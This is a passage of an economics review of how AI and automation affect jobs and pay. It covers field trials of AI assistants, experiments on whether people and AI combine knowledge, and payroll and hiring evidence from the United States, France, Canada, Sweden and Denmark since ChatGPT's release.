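Autor and Thompson describe how pay could recover even if the same machine doesn't get better. Amazon's inventory systems first took over the parts of warehouse work that required thought. The company now wants robots to do much of the physical work, and Autor and Thompson expect that the remaining jobs could be fewer but more technical and better paid. In that case, pay would fall and then rise because machines took over the hard tasks before the easy ones.

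### Evidence that better machines raise wages

None of the studies above tracked wages from a machine's break-even point onwards to see whether they fell and then recovered as the machine improved. There is good evidence that takeover lowers the relative pay of the people it displaces, but the claim that deepening raises pay rests mainly on theory, with some indirect support from studies of firms.

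Three of these studies come closest to a test because the firms they cover invested in machinery for reasons that had little to do with replacing workers.

| Country | What led firms to invest | Employment | Labour share | Mix of workers' skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 2001–2011 | A tax change that let firms deduct the cost of equipment sooner | Rose | No fall | No shift towards skilled workers |
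| Finland | Subsidies for machinery | Rose | No change | No change |
| France | Foreign suppliers of automation equipment became more productive | Rose | No change | No change |

By contrast, French and Danish firms that adopted robots saw their labour share fall by about 10 percent, and robot adopters generally moved away from production workers. Restrepo argues that the investments in the table did not involve machines taking over workers' tasks. The American firms may have used more of the machines they already had, and the Finnish firms bought machines to make new products.

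The French study is the most useful because it isolates firms that were already importing automation equipment from a supplier and then bought more of it. These firms had probably already automated the tasks in question. But Aghion and colleagues, who did the study, think that the machines did replace workers and that the firms grew enough to make up for it. The Finnish study doesn't test deepening either, because the firms used their machines to make new products.

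Even if Restrepo is right about all three, the studies show only that such investment doesn't displace workers at the firm that invests. In the theory, deepening raises wages by making goods cheaper throughout the economy, an effect that can't be measured by comparing firms. The firms' new jobs may also have come from their rivals, as in the furniture example.

Two other results fit the distinction between takeover and deepening. *Robots and Jobs* found that robots affected an area differently from other kinds of capital. In the study of American wage inequality, controlling for other capital investment did not change the relationship between lost tasks and pay. So the losses come from automation rather than from investment in general. Neither result measures how much workers gain when existing machines improve.

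The largest item in the wage table may include such gains. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute 15.4 percentage points of wage growth to other productivity growth within industries, which they calculate by subtracting the effects of automation and new tasks from the total. This remainder would include better versions of old machines, along with better management and everything else. But the wage figure comes from putting the remainder into a model that assumes productivity gains always reach workers, so it cannot test whether those gains do. The same model predicted more than four times the wage growth that occurred.

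In at least one historical case, pay recovered after machines displaced skilled workers. Factories destroyed the hand-loom weavers' trade in the early nineteenth century, and Autor and Thompson note that five decades passed before working-class living standards began to rise. Machines improved a great deal in that time, but new industries also grew, and their effects on pay cannot be separated.

Economists haven't directly tested the prediction that so-so machines hurt workers more than machines that cut costs much more. Acemoglu and colleagues could not test it because they assumed the same 30 percent saving for every machine. A test would need yearly data on what each machine cost, how well it worked, and how pay changed for the people who used to do its tasks. Restrepo wrote in 2023 that researchers could not yet say what share of tasks firms had automated in the previous ten years, or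 whether automation had sped up since the 1980s.

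## Workplace experiments with AI

Experiments usually find that people get more done with AI and that weaker workers gain most, but they can't show whether wages will rise or fall. In a randomised trial, a firm gives an AI tool to workers chosen by lottery and compares their output with the other workers'. This avoids the main problem with the robot studies, where firms that bought machines may have been growing faster anyway. But wages, product prices and customer numbers hardly change during the trial, and all three can change once every firm has the tool.

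### From output per worker to wages

Suppose a trial shows that customer-support agents resolve 15 percent more problems an hour with AI. If every firm adopts the tool and passes the saving on to customers, support gets about 13 percent cheaper at the old wage. The number of agents firms need then depends on how much more support customers want.

| Extra support customers want when its price falls by 1 percent | Problems resolved | Agents needed at the old wage |
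| --- | --- | --- |
| None | no change | −13% |
| 0.5% | +7% | −7% |
| 1% | +15% | no change |
| 2% | +32% | +15% |

Agents' pay will tend to fall in the first two rows and rise in the last. The trial gives the 15 percent figure but doesn't show which row applies. It also doesn't measure how much everyone else benefits from cheaper support.

If AI brings novices up to the level of experienced agents, the experienced ones may also lose their higher pay, as the inventory clerks in Autor and Thompson's study did.

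### Customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses. Mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, their employer gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which suggested replies they could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour. Less skilled agents gained 30 percent, and those with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The most skilled gained little, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. The assistant's training gave extra weight to the best agents' chats, so it probably passed those agents' methods on to others.

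Access to the AI assistant was randomised only in a pilot with about 50 workers. Managers then decided who got it first, and they tended to choose agents who were already better than average. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare each agent's performance before and after getting the assistant, and allow for growing experience, the estimated productivity gain drops from 24 to 15 percent.

The agents earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for hitting targets, which managers estimated at 20 to 40 percent of take-home pay. An agent who got the assistant early could therefore earn more for a while, but the firm could raise the targets once all agents had it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay and make no claim about wages in the wider economy.

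Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, ran a much larger lottery, which Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Generative AI in Action*. For four weeks in early 2024, it gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 customer service agents, who had all been in the job for less than a year. Chats became only 1.1 percent shorter. Customers rated the agents slightly higher, by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

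The small gain is not surprising, since agents used the suggestions in fewer than a third of their chats. The assistant also helped mainly at the start, when agents work out what the problem is, which takes about 36 seconds of a chat lasting nearly eight minutes. Among the best fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back, possibly because using the assistant led these agents to spend longer away from each chat while they dealt with others. AI therefore narrowed the gap between agents partly by making the best ones worse.

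*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews such studies and reports productivity gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. More than 70 percent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, and some participants may just have pasted in the AI's answer. Trials count this as higher worker productivity, but a firm may decide that the task no longer needs a worker.

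### Consultants inside and outside AI's abilities

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) tested how using OpenAI's GPT-4 affected the work of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. About half of the consultants did 18 tasks involved in launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas and drafting a press release, all of which GPT-4 could do well. Consultants with AI completed 12 percent more of the tasks and worked 25 percent faster than those without it, and graders scored their answers about 30 percent higher. Consultants who had done worse on an earlier test gained most.

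The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but interview notes changed what the figures meant. Among consultants without AI, 84.5 percent chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 percent of those with AI alone and 60 percent of those who also received a short lesson in using it. The consultants with AI wrote more persuasive recommendations, even when they chose the wrong brand.

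This was a single case, and much better models have since replaced GPT-4, so it is weak evidence of what AI can't do today. The consultants' failure to notice that the AI was wrong may be a more lasting problem.

### Does the gain last?

A trial of a few weeks can miss what workers learn or forget. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, some with AI and some without. AI helped everyone, especially people with less education, but education still mattered when participants then worked without it. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, cite a trial in which programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI were not significantly more productive, and they scored 17 percent lower on a later comprehension test.

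The support agents who had used the assistant, by contrast, still worked faster when it broke down than they had before they got it. They may have learned more than the programmers in the other trial because they saw good replies to their own customers' questions all day. The programmers who asked the AI to explain things instead of handing it the work also learned about as well as usual.

### Do people and AI combine what they know?

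In the firms that Ide and Talamàs describe, better AI can raise or lower wages depending on whether a person and an AI can combine partial answers. If they can, together they will solve some problems that neither could solve alone.

Most studies test whether a person working with AI does better than either does alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) summarises a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments, in which the pairs did worse on average than the better member alone. In one experiment, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with AI 69 percent.

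These scores don't show whether the pairs solved any cases that neither member would have solved alone. Suppose that, working separately, the person and the AI would both have got the same 45 cases in 100 right. Then 83 cases would have been solved by at least one of them, and 17 by neither. The pair's 69 right answers could all come from the 83, or ten of them could come from the 17. A pair that scored 80 would beat both its members but might have solved none of the 17. Only a score above 83 would prove that they had combined their knowledge.

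The same problem affects studies with more encouraging results. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model's advice did about 10 percent better than either the person or the model did alone. The person and the model may have combined what they knew, or people may just have followed the model's advice when it was good and ignored it when it was bad. The trials with support agents and consultants are even less informative, because they did not measure how the AI would have done alone.

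*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) comes closer because it follows individual cases. In seven medical studies, clinicians made a diagnosis alone, saw an AI's opinion, and then made a final decision. The table shows how often the final decision was right when both the first diagnosis and the AI's opinion were wrong, and how often it was wrong when both were right.

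| Study | Both wrong at first | Of these, right in the end | Both right at first | Of these, wrong in the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee scans | 83 | 1 (1%) | 958 | 11 (1%) |
| Heart traces | 169 | 1 (1%) | 415 | 0 |
| Spinal X-rays | 14 | 10 (71%) | 177 | 16 (9%) |
| Bleeding in the gut | 367 | 4 (1%) | 3,272 | 53 (2%) |
| Small-bowel lesions | 463 | 3 (1%) | 3,086 | 10 (0.3%) |
| Ulcerative colitis | 234 | 52 (22%) | 2,948 | 15 (0.5%) |
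| Colorectal lesions | 1,371 | 245 (18%) | 6,637 | 173 (3%) |

In four of the studies, almost no clinicians found the right answer when both they and the AI had missed it. In the other three, clinicians changed a wrong answer they shared with the AI far more often than a right one, so they weren't switching at random. But the AI may not have caused these corrections. Doctors sometimes correct a mistake when they look at a difficult case again, and none of these comparisons includes clinicians who took a second look without AI.

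The studies also gave the pairs little chance to combine their judgements. Campagner and colleagues treat every diagnosis as a yes-or-no question, so when the clinician and the AI are both wrong, they have given the same answer, and the clinician can correct it only by rejecting an opinion the AI has just confirmed. As *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out, when there are more than two possible answers, a pair can reach one that neither proposed. In five of the seven studies, the AI was also simulated.

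The best evidence that people and AI combine their knowledge comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026). People scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher working with AI than alone. They improved even with a model that scored lower than a typical person, and even on questions that the AI could not answer by itself. In a second dataset, where people only received advice from an AI, they gained nothing on the questions it got wrong. This difference is consistent with people needing a conversation to combine partial answers. But an AI that fails a question once may get it right when asked again, so some of the gain could come from extra attempts.

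### Why an AI's own accuracy is a poor guide

Companies usually test AI systems alone, but Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, prove that an AI's own performance can be almost useless for predicting how much it helps a person. They define the value v of a source of information as how much it reduces the expected cost of mistakes when someone uses it as well as possible. What an AI, A, adds to a person's own knowledge, H, is then

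v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

The ratio of this to v(A), the AI's value alone, can be zero or any positive number. It is zero when the AI has no information that the person lacks.

Amin and colleagues use a rare disease to explain how the ratio can be very large. Suppose one person in 1,000 has the disease, and a doctor starts treatment only if a patient is more likely than not to have it. The doctor notices a symptom that is 100 times as common among people with the disease as among those without it, which raises the patient's chance of having the disease to 9 percent. The AI finds an equally strong sign in the patient's records and also arrives at 9 percent, so neither would start treatment alone. But if the two signs are independent, apart from both being caused by the disease, together they raise the chance to 91 percent.

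So an AI that would never treat anyone by itself can make a big difference to a doctor's decisions, but only if it shows the doctor how strong the evidence is. If it only recommended "don't treat", the doctor would have no reason to change course. The strength of the evidence is a partial solution and the recommendation is a full one, which suggests that the tool's design can determine which kind a pair can share.

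The AI can also do harm. If the doctor and the AI both rely on the same blood test, the chance that the patient is sick is still 9 percent. A doctor who counts the test twice will believe it is 91 percent and treat ten healthy people for every sick one. Amin and colleagues find that weak AI can make people's decisions worse when it draws on much of the same information as they do. If AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, it will eventually do better alone than with them.

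The medical studies show a similar pattern. In the four where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, using it made them more accurate, but still less accurate than the AI alone. In the three where the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI, clinicians with AI did better than either alone. Campagner and colleagues suggest that accurate AI discourages people from correcting it. Part of the explanation may be that a more accurate AI is harder to improve on.

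### An experiment that could tell

Researchers could test whether people and AI combine their knowledge by giving the same problems to four groups. The problems should have many possible answers, only some of them right, and should need more than one kind of knowledge, as the tax cases did.

| Group | What it can do |
| --- | --- |
| People alone | Work for as long as the pairs do, and revise their answers |
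| AI alone | Make as many attempts as it makes in the pairs |
| Pairs, full solutions only | The person sees the AI's complete answers and can accept one, reject it or ask for another |
| Pairs, free conversation | The person and the AI can exchange facts, doubts and half-finished answers |

Each group would need different people, because nobody can try a problem alone and then come to it fresh with an AI. The first two groups would show which problems neither people nor AI can solve alone. Researchers would then count how many of these each kind of pair solves.

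The extra attempts matter because, if an AI solves a problem one time in five, a person who asks five times and can recognise a right answer will get one 67 percent of the time without contributing any knowledge. An experiment that gave the AI alone only one try would often count this as a joint solution. Some moderately hard problems will still look impossible by bad luck, but the pairs who exchange only full solutions would solve those too. If pairs who converse freely solve further problems, that would be good evidence that people and AI had combined partial answers.

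Testing only the problems that both get wrong on their own also takes fewer cases. In the tax example, comparing the pairs' total scores would mean distinguishing 54 percent from 48 percent, which takes roughly 1,100 cases in each group. Among the cases that both get wrong on their own, the comparison would be between about one success in nine and none, which takes far fewer.

The result would show which version of Ide and Talamàs's model applies, which would help predict whether better AI raises or lowers pay. The result could differ between tax advice and programming, and between one year's AI and the next, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment.

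## Employment and pay records since generative AI

Since late 2022, firms in several countries have hired fewer young people for jobs that AI can do, but economists have found almost no effect on pay. Task models mostly make predictions about pay, so much of this evidence tests them only indirectly.

Most of the studies use exposure scores to compare the occupations that AI could affect most with the others.

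### Young workers in American payroll records

The most detailed figures come from ADP, which handles payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They kept only firms that ADP served throughout, so that new ADP customers would not look like hiring.

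Employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of widespread job losses. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Older workers have no comparable gap.

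Total employment in the age group fell by only about 2 percent, not 19 percent, because growth in the less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in the more exposed ones. Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. The rate at which young people left their jobs has fallen since 2022, at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere.

The gap has grown from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states where people use Anthropic's Claude most, relative to the size of the workforce, and fell least in the states where they use it least. This pattern is what one would expect if AI were the cause, although these states probably differ in other ways too.

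### Other possible causes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The next table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations changes when they control for other differences between occupations. It gives separate results for firms in the data since 2018 and firms in the data since 2021.

| Difference between occupations that the comparison allows for | Gap, firms since 2018 | Gap, firms since 2021 |
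| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 points | 19 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points | 17 points |
| Amount of remote work | 15 points | 19 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points | 6 points |
| All three | 8 points | 5 points |

Interest rates started to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and higher rates discourage hiring. But the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. However, the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 rise affected office work.

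Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Leaving them out makes the gap in young people's employment between more and less exposed occupations only slightly smaller, and leaving out computer occupations hardly changes it. But employment also boomed in exposed occupations in general. Between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, young people's employment in them grew by 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, which took until about November 2022. Over-hiring therefore explains the decline before ChatGPT much better than the decline after it.

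Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed jobs mostly go to graduates, who make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. If graduates' prospects got worse for some other reason, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, exposed jobs would look worse too. But if AI is best at what people learn at university, controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. The true effect may lie anywhere between the estimates in the rows with and without education, and most of the smaller estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Education doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment also fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed.

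Researchers also disagree about the role of remote work, which may make firms reluctant to hire beginners. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and hiring. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts instead of payrolls.

The 19 percent figure is a poor guide to the whole American economy, mainly because the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the ADP records show a gap of 13 points, but the Census Bureau's American Community Survey shows only 2. The two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows the most exposed jobs growing much faster than the least exposed. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights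 its respondents explain part of the difference. ADP's sample also over-represents large firms, so some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at smaller ones.

### France, Canada and Sweden

In France, hiring of young people on permanent contracts has fallen most where AI exposure is highest, according to Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026). The study, which Banque de France carried out with the business school HEC Paris, covers people aged 21 to 29 between January 2019 and March 2026. It combines official records of people starting and leaving jobs with a survey of firms' AI use. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the figures for the fall in hiring.

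| Change from November 2022 to March 2026 | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent hires | −28% | −7.5% |
| Permanent contracts ending | −23% | −6% |

Employers now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year into the most exposed occupations, which include translation, journalism and financial analysis. But young people also leave these jobs less often. After changes like those in France, an occupation that used to have 100 starters and 100 leavers a month would have 72 starters and 77 leavers. It would shrink by only five people a month, although it had become much harder to get into. This helps to explain why Banque de France finds no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

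The French figures cover new hires, while the American 19 percent covers everyone in a job, so the two are not directly comparable. It is also unclear whether hiring or quitting fell first. Firms may be hiring less because AI does some of the work, which makes people reluctant to leave their jobs. Or people may be staying in their jobs because the economy is weak, which leaves firms with fewer vacancies to fill.

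The evidence from Canada is less clear. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), by Mehdi and Frenette of Statistics Canada, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. Hiring has slowed, but Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* notes that it slowed regardless of exposure.

In November 2026, a newer Statistics Canada study also found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) adds that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. The fall in those jobs must have another cause, such as the trade dispute with the United States. AI may still have reduced hiring in exposed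 jobs, since French hiring fell in both kinds of job but much more in the exposed ones.

The Bank of Canada found that since 2019, unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in jobs highly exposed to AI, while workers in those jobs have been no more likely than others to leave or lose them. Part of this change may have come before generative AI.

In Sweden, the weaker economy explains most of the fall in job adverts, according to Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026). But in the fields most affected by AI, young people are finding it harder to get work while employment among older workers is rising.

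Some layoffs that employers blame on AI are also poor evidence of its effects. The French Treasury says firms sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies they would have made anyway.

### Why pay has hardly changed

In the American payroll records, base pay has grown at about the same rate whatever a worker's age or exposure to AI. Average pay can hide a fall in pay if firms stop hiring low-paid beginners, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked separately at workers who stayed with their employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, for older and young workers alike. Among young new hires, starting pay had no clear link to exposure. The records leave out bonuses, commissions, overtime and shares, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed jobs.

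This contradicts the theory less than it may seem to. In most task models, wages fall until firms want to employ everyone. Real employers are slow to change salaries, so a firm that needs less junior work at the usual salary will hire fewer juniors before it lowers the salary. In Fan's simulation, about 40 percent of a shift in demand between occupations shows up as changes in pay, but almost none has so far in the ADP records.

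The loss may also appear in the pay of people who end up in other jobs. Suppose 100 graduates would each have earned $50,000 as junior analysts. Firms hire only 81 of them, at the same salary, and the other 19 take jobs that pay $35,000. The average pay of the 100 falls by almost 6 percent, to $47,150, although analysts' pay hasn't changed. To detect this fall, researchers would need to follow everyone who might have become an analyst.

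Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest another possibility, based on Autor and Thompson's work on expertise. AI may take over the easy parts of some jobs, which raises pay, and the hard parts of others, which lowers it. The two effects could cancel out in average pay.

The best evidence on pay comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, covering 11 occupations that AI chatbots are likely to affect. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, then compared how these changed for people and workplaces that used chatbots and those that did not.

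*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* finds that AI chatbots had no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and rules out effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT appeared. It also finds no effect among heavy users, people who reported large benefits, early-career jobs or occupations with flexible pay. The result for flexible pay suggests that rigid salaries are not the only reason for the lack of change.

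The update, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), reaches the same conclusion about earnings and hours but finds that people have new tasks, such as checking what the AI produces and fitting it into the firm's other systems. Some chatbot users have also moved to better-paid occupations, although too few to affect average earnings.

The Danish result does not rule out a general effect of AI on wages. If AI lowered pay throughout an occupation, chatbot users and non-users would lose equally, and comparing them would show no effect. This happened in the translation example, where everybody took the same pay cut. The study also ends two years after ChatGPT's release, before the more capable AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

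The effects economists have forecast are also small over so short a period. Acemoglu (2024) forecast that the average wage would rise by about 1 percent over ten years. A study that can rule out only changes above 2 percent after two years cannot test this forecast.

### Takeover, deepening or help

Exposure scores don't measure how AI is used in a job. Suppose an airline uses AI to answer questions that its support staff used to answer, a bank uses AI to improve a simple chatbot that replaced its support staff years ago, and a phone company gives its support staff an AI that suggests replies. The work is the same in all three cases, so it gets the same exposure score. But the airline's use of AI is a takeover, which can lower wages, while the bank's is deepening, which tends to raise them. The phone company's AI helps its workers, whose pay then depends on how much more support customers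 want.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues approximate this distinction using data on how people use Claude. Anthropic sorts conversations by whether people hand a task over to the AI or work on it with the AI. Young people's employment fell by about 10 percent more for each standard deviation increase in how often people hand tasks over. The difference was about 4 percent for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for older ones. Working together with AI goes with slightly faster employment growth among people over 40 and has no clear effect on the young.

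This is the best available sign that hiring fell because AI took over workers' tasks. But Claude itself classifies the conversations, and a person who asks it for a complete draft may still be employed to edit it. The data also don't show how much the firm saves, so they can't distinguish so-so automation from AI that is far cheaper than a junior employee.

The theory predicts that wages recover if AI keeps improving at tasks it has already taken over. AI improved greatly between July 2025 and June 2026, yet the gap in young people's employment widened. AI may have reached the break-even point on more tasks, or more firms may have started using it, and either could hide a recovery caused by its improvement at tasks it took over earlier.

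Comparing occupations could not show the whole recovery, because gains that all workers share do not appear in the comparison, as in the studies of robots. Researchers can use these records to test whether exposed workers have fallen behind others, and whether this happened through hiring, layoffs or pay.

### Online freelancers

Changes in pay are easier to see on freelance websites, because clients and freelancers agree on a new price for each job. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied a large platform after the release of ChatGPT. Compared with other freelancers, those in the most affected occupations, such as editing and proofreading, got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 percent less. They therefore earned about 3 percent less per job, because either prices fell or the jobs got smaller. Freelancers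 with the best records did no better than the rest.

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for freelance writing and coding jobs fell 21 percent relative to postings for jobs that need manual skills. The remaining jobs were more complex and paid more, so the work can look better paid even when freelancers are worse off.

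Suppose clients used to post 50 simple jobs at $40 and 50 difficult ones at $100. If AI takes over 30 of the simple jobs, the average price rises from $70 to about $83. But clients now pay freelancers $5,800 in total instead of $7,000, and no job pays more than before. A researcher looking only at average prices might mistake this increase for the recovery the theory predicts.

In *AI and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) argue that freelancers benefit from improvements in AI while it is weak, because they use it as a tool, but that past a certain point it competes with them and every improvement hurts them. Qiao and colleagues judged that AI had already passed this point in translation but not in web development. After ChatGPT's release, translators got fewer jobs and earned less, while web developers gained.

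This can be true even if wages recover as they do in the translation example. Qiao and colleagues study earnings within one occupation, whereas the recovery raises pay in the work former translators have moved to, so a freelancer who keeps translating would not benefit from it.

All three studies cover at most about the first year after ChatGPT, which is too short to test for a recovery. To test for one, researchers would have to follow the same freelancers for several years, including in any new work, and track the quality and price of AI for their old tasks. They would also need to know who left the platform, since people who stop freelancing disappear from its records.

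### Labour's share of American income

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of American gross domestic income, the total that people and firms earn from production, including profits and rents. According to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026), 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share is below half.

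This fall is in the direction that takeover predicts, but it could have other causes. Labour's share was already falling for decades before generative AI. It also tends to fall when profits grow faster than pay, for example because firms raise their markups. And the figure covers only employees, so it drops when people become self-employed, even if they earn as much as before.

AI can also lower labour's share of income without replacing any workers. When firms spend heavily on data centres, the companies that sell chips and computing power make large profits, which count as income from capital. Gross domestic income also includes depreciation, which is high for AI chips because they go out of date quickly.

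The shortfall in young people's jobs is too small to have changed labour's share of income much. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI when ChatGPT appeared. A 19 percent shortfall in those jobs equals about 1 percent of all workers, and young workers earn less than average. Even if none of them had found other work and owners of capital had received all their pay, labour's share would have fallen by less than half a percentage point over three and a half years.

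A fall in labour's share of income doesn't necessarily lower pay. If the share falls from 50 to 49.6 percent, growth of about 0.8 percent in output per worker is enough to keep average pay the same.
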